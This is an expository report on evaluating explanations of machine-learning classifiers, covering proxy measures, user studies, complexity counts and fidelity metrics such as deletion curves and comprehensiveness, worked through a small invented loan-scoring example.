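# How Explanations of Machine-Learning Classifiers Are Evaluated: Proxy Measures, Usability Tests and Tests in the Real Task

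## What is being judged, and the three ways of judging it

A classifier is a trained computer model that assigns an input to one of a set of classes, usually by computing a score for each class. Banks use classifiers to screen loan applications, and courts in the United States use one named COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Many classifiers have so many interacting parts that nobody can follow how they get from input to answer. The field of explainable AI tries to help people understand such models. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) define an explanation as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that people can understand. Some explanations cover the whole model, but most cover a single answer, such as the refusal of one applicant's loan.

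Researchers have found it easier to invent explanation methods than to show that the explanations are any good. To evaluate an explanation, they can compute some property of it without involving people, test people on a simplified task, or test the intended users on their real work. It matters a good deal whether the tests that are easier to run can replace the harder ones.

An invented loan classifier, small enough to work through by hand, makes it easier to compare the forms an explanation can take. Every applicant starts with a refusal score of 0.1. The classifier adds 0.6 for a missed payment, high debt or both, adds 0.2 for a short job history, and refuses applicants who score 0.5 or more. An applicant with all three problems therefore scores 0.9. Having both a missed payment and high debt adds no more than having one of them, and this overlap causes most of the difficulty in explaining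 the score.

### Forms of explanation

A model small enough to read can serve as its own explanation. Decision trees (a branching series of questions), lists of if-then rules and sparse linear models (a weighted sum of a few features) can qualify. The loan classifier's decisions reduce to one rule: refuse anyone with a missed payment or high debt. Job history is not in the rule because on its own it raises the score only to 0.3. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on such models, and that they often lose little or no accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, yet a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well.

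When a classifier is too big to read, or its owner keeps it secret, researchers can fit a simpler model to its outputs and show people that model instead. Rudin criticizes these surrogate models. A surrogate that matched the original everywhere would make the original redundant, so a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, and a user who knows that it agrees with the classifier 90% of the time cannot tell which cases are in the other 10%. A surrogate can also match the classifier's outputs but compute them differently. For example, a surrogate for a rearrest predictor might rely on race even though the predictor never uses race, because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data.

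A simple model can match a classifier more easily near one input than across all inputs. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), is based on this idea. To explain how a classifier labelled a text, LIME deletes random sets of words, records the classifier's score for each altered copy, and fits a linear model limited to a handful of words. Copies close to the original count for more in the fitting. The weights of the fitted model are the explanation. In one illustration, a classifier diagnoses flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

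*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which is based on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. The calculation starts from a baseline and adds the features of the actual case one at a time. Each feature's attribution is the change in score when it is added, averaged over every possible order. For example, suppose an applicant with a missed payment, high debt and a short job history scores 0.9, and a baseline applicant with none of these scores 0.1. The three features can be added in six orders. A missed payment adds 0.6 in the three orders where it comes before high debt and nothing in the other three, so it gets 0.3. High debt gets 0.3 for the same reason. Short job history adds 0.2 in every order, so it gets 0.2. The three attributions sum to 0.8, the difference between the two applicants'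 scores.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing up a score has this summing property together with two others they consider desirable. Even with this proof, there is more than one way to calculate Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that researchers use many versions, with very different results for the same model. SHAP starts from the model's average output, whereas the loan figures start from a single reference applicant, a version that Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley. Choosing the reference is also difficult. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives a case where a baseline of all zeros produces counterintuitive numbers, because what zero means for a feature can be arbitrary.

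LIME weights and Shapley values are feature attributions, which give each feature a number for how much it pushed the score up or down. For images, the attribution is usually a heat map laid over the picture.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, though the paper notes that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than the single closest one. For the loan applicant with all three problems, clearing the missed payment alone leaves the score at 0.9, because the debt still triggers the full 0.6. The applicant has to clear both to bring the score down to 0.3. An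 applicant who read only the attributions (0.3, 0.3 and 0.2) might reasonably have guessed that fixing one of the two larger problems would achieve most of the needed reduction.

An explanation can also consist of other cases. The bank could show the applicant's file next to the most similar past files, or next to a prototype, a typical member of the refused class. Some methods pick out the training examples that most influenced the model.

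### Why nobody can simply check the answer

In principle, it is easy to test a classifier by holding back some cases with known outcomes and counting how many it gets right. Explanations are harder to test because the correct ones aren't recorded. A bank's files, for example, show who repaid a loan but not the correct explanation of a score. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* attributes the difficulty of evaluating explanations to this lack of ground truth, and adds that only simulated data can supply something resembling it.

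Even complete knowledge of the classifier may not be enough to judge an explanation. The loan formula is fully known, yet three different numbers for the effect of the missed payment are defensible. The missed payment adds 0.6 to the score of an applicant with no other problem. Removing it from the applicant who has all three problems changes the score by 0. The Shapley calculation gives 0.3. Each number answers a different question, and nobody can learn from the formula which question the applicant had in mind.

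An explanation that seems sensible may still be incorrect, and Nauta and colleagues collect several warnings against using plausibility as a substitute for a missing answer key. An odd-looking explanation may come from a faulty explanation method, or it may accurately describe a faulty classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of the second case. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94% on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one answer picked out the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned from message headers. Grading this explanation by how reasonable it looked would have meant rejecting it, even though it exposed the flaw.

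The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Rudin shows heat maps for a photograph of a dog, including one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The two look essentially the same. Someone who saw only the husky map would probably have found it convincing.

### The three levels

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that such evaluation relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, which researchers still use. Their names for the levels are cumbersome, so this report uses plainer ones.

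| Plain name | Doshi-Velez and Kim's name | Who takes part | The task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy measure | Functionally-grounded evaluation | Nobody | None; a computer calculates a quantity that stands in for explanation quality |
| Usability test | Human-grounded evaluation | Usually lay people | A simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one |
| In-context test | Application-grounded evaluation | Experts in the domain | The real task, or part of it |

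A strict in-context test uses the real task and real data. It gives the strongest evidence because it measures how well the explanation serves its purpose. If a hospital wants explanations that help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors should diagnose patients with and without them, and the researcher should count errors found or diagnoses improved. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how much explanations written by people help others do the same task. These tests take experts' time and careful experimental design. Doshi-Velez and Kim would also accept a shortened task, which makes it easier to recruit experts but loses some of the realism that justifies the effort.

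A usability test costs less because lay people can take part, and there are many more of them than experts. It suits general questions that require the researcher to control how hard the task is, such as which kinds of explanation people understand best under severe time pressure. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three designs. In the first, people choose the better of two explanations. In the second, called forward simulation, they predict the classifier's output from the input and the explanation, whether or not that output is right. In the third, they work out what would have to change for the output to change. A participant who understands the loan classifier should predict a refusal for the applicant with all three problems, and should see that paying off the debt will not help while the missed payment remains on record.

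Proxy measures need computing time but no participants or ethics board approval. Molnar's example is the depth of a decision tree. A shallower tree that predicts about as well can count as a better explanation, but only if researchers already know that the intended users understand trees. Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that proxy measures are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model being used. They also allow proxy measures when a method is too immature to test on people or when such a test would be unethical. Researchers have many candidates to validate. Timo Speith counts nearly 250 properties proposed for evaluating explainable AI across 160 publications, in *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), the report of a research seminar.

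Doshi-Velez and Kim call it essential that the three levels of evaluation inform each other. The needs of real tasks should shape the simplified ones, and a method's results on proxy measures should reflect how it performs in real settings. They list the links between levels as open problems. One example is how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes, when a single prototype can hold far more information than a single feature.

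Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest building a large table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, where each cell records how well the method helped people with the task. One cell might record how much a decision tree of depth less than four helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. Statistical analysis of the table could then show which features of tasks and methods matter, and so which proxies are reliable for which purpose. They concede that every cell needs its own study in a real application. In the meantime, they ask researchers to match their claims to their evaluations. A researcher who reports an improved proxy score may claim a better optimised model, but can't yet claim that the explanation helps doctors.

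### How often researchers use each level

Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers supported their method only with a few examples that looked good. About 58% evaluated it quantitatively, and 22% ran a study with people. Only 23% of those studies used domain experts, so roughly one paper in twenty reached the in-context level, even if every study with experts is counted. Reliance on examples alone declined over the period, while the share of papers with a user study stayed at around 20%.

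In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) counted 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They had a language model answer a fixed list of questions about each paper, and it agreed with their own reading in 88% of a sample of 25 answers. In 56% of the papers, the researchers claimed to have tested fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier does. Only 11% included a user study. This is weak evidence that the share with user studies has halved since 2020, because the two reviews cover different conferences and Moshkovitz and colleagues did not restrict theirs to papers with a new method.

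Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure, 0.7%, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 papers for signs of human testing, read the 253 candidates, and confirmed that 128 had tested an explanation with people. The figure is best taken as a minimum, because the search included phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", a common name for such work. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) had already found 220 user-study papers published by July 2022, and Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 in *Position*. Even 607 is only a little more than 3% of 18,254. Suh and colleagues similarly note that if their search had missed nine in ten of the relevant papers, the true share would still be only 7%.

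People who use explanations in practice seem to check them no more thoroughly. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Four had run a user study, eight had not evaluated fidelity or had assumed it, and fifteen said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty. Twenty-six nevertheless said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly, and they may be right, but the survey provides no independent way to check.

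*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) reports the same heavy tilt towards proxy measures across eleven surveys of the field, and *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) still describes such measures as dominant. Cost explains much of this preference, though some researchers defend it on principle. According to Nauta and colleagues, these researchers argue that participants favour simple explanations that fit their expectations, which penalises a method that accurately reports a classifier's strange behaviour. They also argue that small changes of settings can generate thousands of different explanations, far more than human studies could cover. These are good reasons not to judge an explanation's correctness by participants' approval, but they do not establish that a correct explanation is useful to the person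 who receives it.

Including participants does not guarantee a useful test. Most of the user studies that Pičulin and colleagues analysed bore little resemblance to the real users and setting, and most lacked a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations. Placebo explanations are random or irrelevant, and they help separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of being shown any explanation.

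## Complexity of the model and of the explanation

Many proxy measures are based on the idea that simpler models and explanations are easier to understand. Designers of rule-learning algorithms mostly took this for granted. In 2000 the computer scientist Michael Pazzani objected that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, as Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) recall in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*. Researchers have since tested the idea in several studies, and it holds for some kinds of complexity and some tasks.

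### Counting the parts

Researchers measure complexity by counting parts, and which parts they count depends on the form of the model. For a decision tree, they usually measure the depth (the largest number of questions before an answer) or count the leaves (the end points that hold the answers). For rules, they count the rules, the conditions in each rule, or the total number of conditions. For a linear model, they count the nonzero coefficients (weights), because a feature whose coefficient is zero has no effect on the result. Algorithm designers have also counted the connections in a neural network, according to *Comprehensibility of classification trees* (2014).

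The loan classifier refuses anyone with a missed payment or high debt, and a developer could write that policy in any of these forms:

| Form | The loan policy in that form | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Missed payment? If yes, refuse. If no, high debt? If yes, refuse. If no, accept. | Depth 2, 3 leaves |
| Rules | Refuse if missed payment. Refuse if high debt. Otherwise accept. | 2 rules, 2 conditions |
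| Linear model | One point for a missed payment, one for high debt. Refuse at one point or more. | 2 non-zero coefficients |
| Decision table | One row for each combination of the two problems | 4 rows |

The size of the whole tree may matter little to a reader who follows one path to get one answer. If 60 of 100 applicants have a missed payment, the tree classifies those 60 with one question and the other 40 with two, an average of 1.4 questions. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, Piltaver and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people 98 questions about trees. They proposed measures that weight the depth of the leaves and the amount of branching on the path to them.

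For a feature attribution, the simplest measure of complexity is the number of features shown. LIME keeps this number low by limiting the fitted model to a handful of words. But this count gives an attribution of 0.001 the same weight as one of 0.6, so a researcher may prefer to measure how concentrated the attribution is, for example with the L1/L2 ratio. L1 is the sum of the attributions' absolute values, and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio is 1 when a single feature has the whole attribution, and rises to √n when n features share it equally.

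The applicant with all three problems had attributions of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. L1 is 0.8, L2 is √0.22 or about 0.47, and the ratio is about 1.71, just below the maximum of √3, or 1.73. Doubling every attribution would leave the ratio unchanged, which helps when two methods use different scales. But the maximum grows with the number of features and reaches 100 for a heat map of 10,000 pixels, so raw ratios for inputs of different sizes are not comparable. A low ratio also does not make an explanation good. An explanation that put the whole 0.8 on the missed payment would have the minimum ratio of 1, but it would hide the fact that high debt counts just as much.

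### The classifier and its explanation

A complexity score may describe the classifier or the explanation, and the two can differ in complexity. A neural network with millions of connections can have a LIME explanation that is six words long and easy to read. Conversely, the loan classifier's decisions depend on two features, but the Shapley explanation lists three, because a short job history raises the classifier's score without ever changing a decision.

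In rule-based classifiers, the complexity of the model is easy to confuse with the complexity of an explanation. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that the whole set of rules is the model, while the one rule that applies to a case can serve as its explanation. A bank whose model has 200 rules could truthfully report that its explanations are one rule long. That would suit an applicant, but a regulator checking for discrimination would still have to read all 200. Shortening an explanation can also reduce its fidelity, since the part left out may be something the classifier uses.

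Researchers should report complexity together with accuracy, because it is easy to make a model simple if nothing else matters. For example, a model that refuses every applicant needs no conditions. Kliegr reported both measures in a doctoral thesis on rule learning. His method removed surplus rules and conditions from the output of an established algorithm. Over 22 datasets, it cut the total number of conditions by 53% on average, while accuracy stayed at the same level.

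### Counts across different forms

The four versions of the loan policy give the same answer for every applicant, but their counts range from two to four. This does not mean that the table is twice as hard to read as the rules. Doshi-Velez and Kim raised an even harder comparison, between a few features and a few prototypes. A prototype of a refused applicant is an entire loan file. If the file has 40 entries, a model with one prototype shows the reader 40 values, though a loan officer might recognise the file at a glance as a familiar type of case.

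In psychology, a chunk is a group of items that a person handles as one unit. The letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember until the reader sees them as CIA, FBI and NSA. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose chunks as the basic units of explanation and note that expertise affects which chunks a person has. The same explanation can therefore have fewer chunks for an expert than for a novice.

In *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026) compared three forms of one model. They asked 186 people, nearly all without military experience, to play a soldier who must decide whether a car approaching a checkpoint is hostile. The answer depended on whether the driver was alone, whether the car slowed down, and whether there was any other sign of a threat. One group learned a sparse tree, which classifies a car with several occupants as harmless after the first question. Another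 learned a complete tree, which always goes through all three questions. The third group learned a table of the eight possible combinations and was told to shoot if the risk was above 50%. All three models gave the same answers. Keller and colleagues count four fixed parameters in the sparse tree and eight in each of the other two models.

Participants studied their model for three minutes, then classified cars in video clips until they had got every combination right five times in a row. Users of the sparse tree needed a median of 47 trials, against 52.5 for the complete tree and 50.5 for the table. Their average error rate was 10.1%, against 12.6% for the complete tree and 13.1% for the table. These results fit the counts. But in a surprise memory test 12 to 15 minutes later, 79% of the people who had learned the complete tree reproduced it perfectly, compared with 48% for the table, even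 though both models have a count of eight. For the sparse tree, the figure was 94%. Keller and colleagues call all the effects large in their abstract, but label most of them small or medium in their results.

Some participants also simplified the models for themselves. Eight users of the complete tree and nine users of the table said afterwards that they had reduced the model to a single sentence, compared with one user of the sparse tree. Counting the parts shown on the screen therefore does not measure how many parts people keep in mind.

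Tables did much better in an older experiment. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) had people solve problems using decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules, whose conditions compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. People were most accurate, fastest and most confident with tables. They answered less accurately, more slowly and less confidently with larger models. Fürnkranz and colleagues note as weaknesses that the link with size was less clear in parts of the study and that the paper does not report whether participants knew anything about the subject matter.

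The task may explain why tables came first in one experiment and last in the other. Keller and colleagues discuss a theory by the information-systems researcher Iris Vessey, which predicts that tables help people look up single values and trees help them see how facts relate. The people at the simulated checkpoint also had to work from memory, and eight rows are a lot to remember. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026), 22 clinicians diagnosed lung disease with a conversational AI system. They reported the lowest mental load with decision trees and the highest with flowcharts, even though the two look alike. The researchers detected no effect of form on diagnostic accuracy, but with 22 people they could easily have missed one.

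### Length, new concepts and repetition

Counting parts makes more sense when the explanations share a form, and researchers can then test which parts are hardest for the reader. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, did this with decision sets, collections of if-then rules in which the reader looks for the line that applies. They wrote rules by hand about which foods or medicines suit imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Over six experiments they recruited 900 people online and kept 367; most of those excluded had failed the practice questions. Participants had three kinds of task: predict the system's recommendation, check a given recommendation against the rules, or work out whether changing one fact about the alien would change the verdict on a recommendation.

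Lage and colleagues varied the length of the explanation from two to ten lines, and the number of terms in each line's output from two to five. In other experiments they varied the number of new concepts (one, three or five) and how many times the same conditions reappeared. A new concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, such as "rainy and grumpy or calm".

Each new concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, each extra line about one second, and each extra output term about two. Repeated conditions had no reliable effect. Designers who train rule sets to avoid repetition have therefore been removing the kind of complexity that seems to slow readers least.

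Participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the explanation named a new concept and defined it once than when the rules spelled out the full combination each time, even though naming can make an explanation shorter. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports the same result from an earlier round of this research. Lage and colleagues suggest that readers may lose time going back and forth between the definition and the line that uses it.

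None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. This does not show that complexity is harmless, because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed and had excluded people who could not do the practice questions. They expect that under a time limit, the explanations that took longer to use would lead to more mistakes. Participants also rated the slower explanations as harder to use, but they were paid a fixed amount, so slower questions also lowered their hourly pay.

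The kind of question affected response time more than length did. In the medical version of the length experiment, people took 21 seconds longer to work out the effect of a changed fact than to predict a recommendation. That is over twice the estimated increase from lengthening the explanation from two lines to ten. In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found that colours, the position of text on the screen and the choice between rules and paragraphs also affected speed and accuracy, though none of these changes the number of rules or conditions.

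### Simple models and better decisions

Lage and colleagues measured whether people could follow an explanation. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues also measured whether it improved people's judgement, in four experiments with 3,800 participants. Their model predicted the prices of New York apartments rather than classifying them, and they warn that classification tasks might give different results. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its formula or did not. Everyone saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each and the same predicted prices, so any difference between groups had to come from how the model was presented.

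In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. For each apartment, those with a model guessed its prediction, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, guessed the predictions best. People who saw the eight-feature formula guessed worse than those who saw no formula. This suggests that a long explanation can be less useful than no explanation, though the researchers had not set out to test this.

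The people who could best predict the model's prices did not make better use of the model. On ordinary apartments, copying the model's price would have made them more accurate, yet the estimates of people who saw the two-feature formula were no closer to the model's prices than the estimates of people given the hidden eight-feature model. The final apartment was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it adds the same amount for every bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not, even though the formula showed where the mistake came from.

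The result held up when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the US median. They suspected that the formula drew attention away from the odd apartment, and that guessing the model's price first had pulled people's own estimates towards it. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the harm from the visible formula disappeared. In the fourth, which dropped the guessing step, the harm returned except among people who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The participants were lay people and the study covers only one kind of model, but it is good evidence that an explanation can be short and easy to apply without helping people catch errors.

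### Why longer rules can be more convincing

Some people prefer longer explanations. Fürnkranz and colleagues showed participants 158 pairs of machine-learned rules and asked which rule in each pair was more plausible. The rules in a pair covered a similar number of cases but usually differed in length. In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise. The long rule was that it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, one ring and a brown spore print.

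The 258 participants made 1,002 judgements. They tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms, with a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and preference (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was 0.20 for rules about the quality of living in cities and close to zero for rules about traffic accidents and films. Participants did not significantly favour shorter rules in any of the four subjects.

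One reason may be that a rule can identify something but leave out most of what people know about it. A trunk is enough to identify an elephant, but a description that adds the tusks, big ears and grey skin is more satisfying. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred explanations that gave a weight to every attribute. They also cite a study in which 100 students found larger models more comprehensible for labour agreements, a subject they were expected to know, and smaller models more comprehensible for contact lenses, a subject they were not expected to know.

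Another reason people prefer longer rules is that they misread the word "and". Each added condition narrows a rule, but a reader may think it adds another group that the rule covers. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with participants who had passed questions on the meaning of "and". The preference for longer rules vanished for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. However, the extra questions raised the failure rate on the entry quiz from 13% to 44% in the mushroom task, so the remaining participants may have differed in other ways.

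Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish between how comprehensible a model is and how plausible it is. A model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. Their experiments measured plausibility, and participants did not have to classify anything using the rules. In a further test, participants were told how often each rule about films was right and how many films it covered. Their preferences followed the percentage right but not the number of films, though a percentage based on 55 films is much less reliable than one based on 995. Acceptance still matters, because a doctor who finds a rule too simple may ignore it. But if a bank lengthened its explanations until applicants stopped objecting, it would have no evidence that they understood any better why they had been refused.

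### Where the counts are useful

Complexity counts are most useful for comparing models of the same form and similar accuracy, when earlier tests have shown that people can use that form. A developer with two equally accurate decision sets can reasonably choose the one with five lines over the one with ten. Going by Lage and colleagues' figures, the developer should add several lines rather than introduce one new concept. Such choices can be expected to save a few seconds of reading time.

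The case for measuring how concentrated an attribution is remains weaker, because none of these experiments varied concentration. A low L1/L2 ratio means that a few features dominate the explanation, but it doesn't measure whether readers benefit from that. Counts need little experimental support at the extremes, though. Lage and colleagues find it hard to imagine that anyone would consider a tree with 5,000 nodes as interpretable as one with five, and a developer can reject the larger tree as an explanation without testing it on people.

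## Fidelity: whether the explanation matches the classifier

An explanation scores better on complexity counts when it leaves things out, even things the classifier uses. Fidelity measures should show how much these omissions worsen the match between the explanation and the classifier. They should also catch explanations that are wrong because the method that produced them is faulty.

In the United States, fidelity is partly a legal matter. A lender that refuses someone credit must state its principal reasons, and these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write that the requirement is meant to make it harder for lenders to discriminate and to teach applicants what to correct or improve. A notice that named the wrong factor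 would achieve neither aim.

### Agreement between a surrogate and the classifier

For a surrogate model, the usual measure is the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the classifier, as in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023). The loan classifier has three yes-or-no features, so there are eight possible inputs. The rule "refuse if missed payment or high debt" agrees with the classifier on all eight. The shorter rule "refuse if missed payment" agrees on six, because it accepts applicants with high debt but no missed payment, whom the classifier refuses whether or not they have a short job history.

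Some of the eight inputs are more common among real applicants than others. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) therefore also defines a version of fidelity that weights each input by how common it is. If applicants with high debt and no missed payment make up 2% of the total, the shorter rule has a fidelity of 98% by this measure. But it is wrong about everyone in that 2%, and any of them who read it would think the bank had made a mistake.

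A surrogate can also agree with the classifier in a high percentage of cases and explain nothing. If the classifier refuses 12% of applicants, a surrogate that accepts everyone will agree with it 88% of the time. A fidelity figure is therefore hard to judge without knowing the highest score possible from giving every applicant the same answer.

Averages also hide low fidelity for some groups in real data. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) fitted surrogates to whole classifiers and compared fidelity across subgroups of people. The gaps ranged from 0 to 13.5%. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority, and gaps remained even when the classifier's training data contained equal numbers from each group.

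Researchers can also compare scores instead of final answers. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) measures the average squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the classifier's over a chosen distribution of inputs. This distribution can differ from the one used to fit the surrogate, and the choice can change the result. For example, the Shapley attributions for the applicant with all three problems can also serve as a linear surrogate, which starts at 0.1 and adds 0.3 for a missed payment, 0.3 for high debt and 0.2 for a short job history. This surrogate matches the classifier exactly for applicants with both or neither of the two main problems, but its score is 0.3 too low for applicants with only one, so the average squared difference for that group is 0.09.

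### What a simpler surrogate costs

The loan rules show the trade-off between complexity and fidelity. Dropping one of the two conditions halves the length of the rule and lowers its fidelity by two percentage points. Whether the shorter rule is good enough depends on the reader. It might be enough for a manager who wants a rough picture of the bank's policy, but it would be useless to the 2% of applicants for whom it no longer matches the classifier's decision.

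Some complicated classifiers have a simpler equivalent with perfect fidelity. A random forest, for example, combines the answers of many decision trees. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2020 method by Vidal and Schiffer that turns any such forest into the smallest single tree that always gives the same answer, though that tree may still be too large to read. Even checking whether a given tree matches a forest everywhere is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Developers therefore usually settle for agreement on a finite sample.

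Fidelity also depends on the form of the surrogate. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) found that decision trees of size 31 matched the original models substantially better than rule lists and decision sets did, probably because the other two forms needed numerical features cut into bins, which gave them many more inputs and made them more likely to overfit.

For some cases, a developer can also avoid using an explanation that only imitates the classifier. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes hybrid models in which a set of rules decides the cases it can and a black-box model decides the rest. The rules have perfect fidelity for the cases they cover because they make those decisions. The developer then reports the share of cases the rules cover, which is easier to interpret than a percentage of agreement between an explanation and a classifier.

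*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls agreement on answers external fidelity. Internal fidelity requires the surrogate to reach its answers in the same way as the classifier, and the paper notes a lack of methods for measuring this in rules extracted from tree ensembles. Even the two-condition loan rule falls short of internal fidelity, because it omits job history.

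### Deletion and insertion curves

Researchers usually test a heat map by removing the features it ranks highest and measuring how the classifier's score changes, because a heat map doesn't predict a class that they could compare with the classifier's. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two such tests for images. The deletion test blanks out pixels from most to least important and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the explanation is good, the probability falls early, so the area under the probability curve is small. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a large area is better.

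Petsiuk and colleagues wanted tests that did not depend on what people consider important, because a classifier may recognise cars partly by the road beneath them. The tests are still in use. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026), for example, computes both curves in 100 steps and replaces removed pixels with the average colour of the dataset.

The same tests work on the loan applicant with all three problems, if removing a feature means setting that problem to absent. The missed payment and high debt are interchangeable, so there are only three distinct orders to compare. Each area listed below is the area under the straight lines joining the scores, with a total width of 1.

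| Order of importance | Scores during deletion | Area (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, high debt, job history | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Missed payment, job history, high debt | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Job history, missed payment, high debt | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.57 |

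The middle row is the best order by insertion and the worst by deletion. The score falls sharply only once both main problems have been removed, so an explanation does better by deletion if it lists them together. During insertion, adding the second main problem doesn't change the score, so an explanation does better if it lists that problem last. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. The top row then scores highest, with 0.07 against 0 and −0.07 for the others, and its order is also consistent with the Shapley values.

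For images, different kinds of heat map also do well on the two tests. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), a map that spreads importance widely does better at insertion because it brings in more secondary evidence. The paper's own explanation method did best at deletion, while RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced alongside the tests, did best at insertion.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

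When the explanation is a selected set of features, two subtractions can replace the curves. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined them for text classifiers, where the explanation R is a set of words from the input x, and f is the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the classifier's confidence falls when the words selected by the explanation are removed. Low sufficiency is the good result, despite its name, because it means that those words alone keep the confidence close to its original level.

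The applicant with all three problems has a score of 0.9, and the table shows four possible explanations of it.

| Explanation | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Short job history | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Missed payment, high debt | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
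| Missed payment, short job history | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |

Of the two single-feature explanations, short job history scores better on comprehensiveness, because removing the missed payment has no effect while the high debt remains. The missed payment scores better on sufficiency, because it is enough for a refusal by itself. A bank that chose between them by comprehensiveness would therefore name the short job history, the only problem that could not have caused a refusal by itself.

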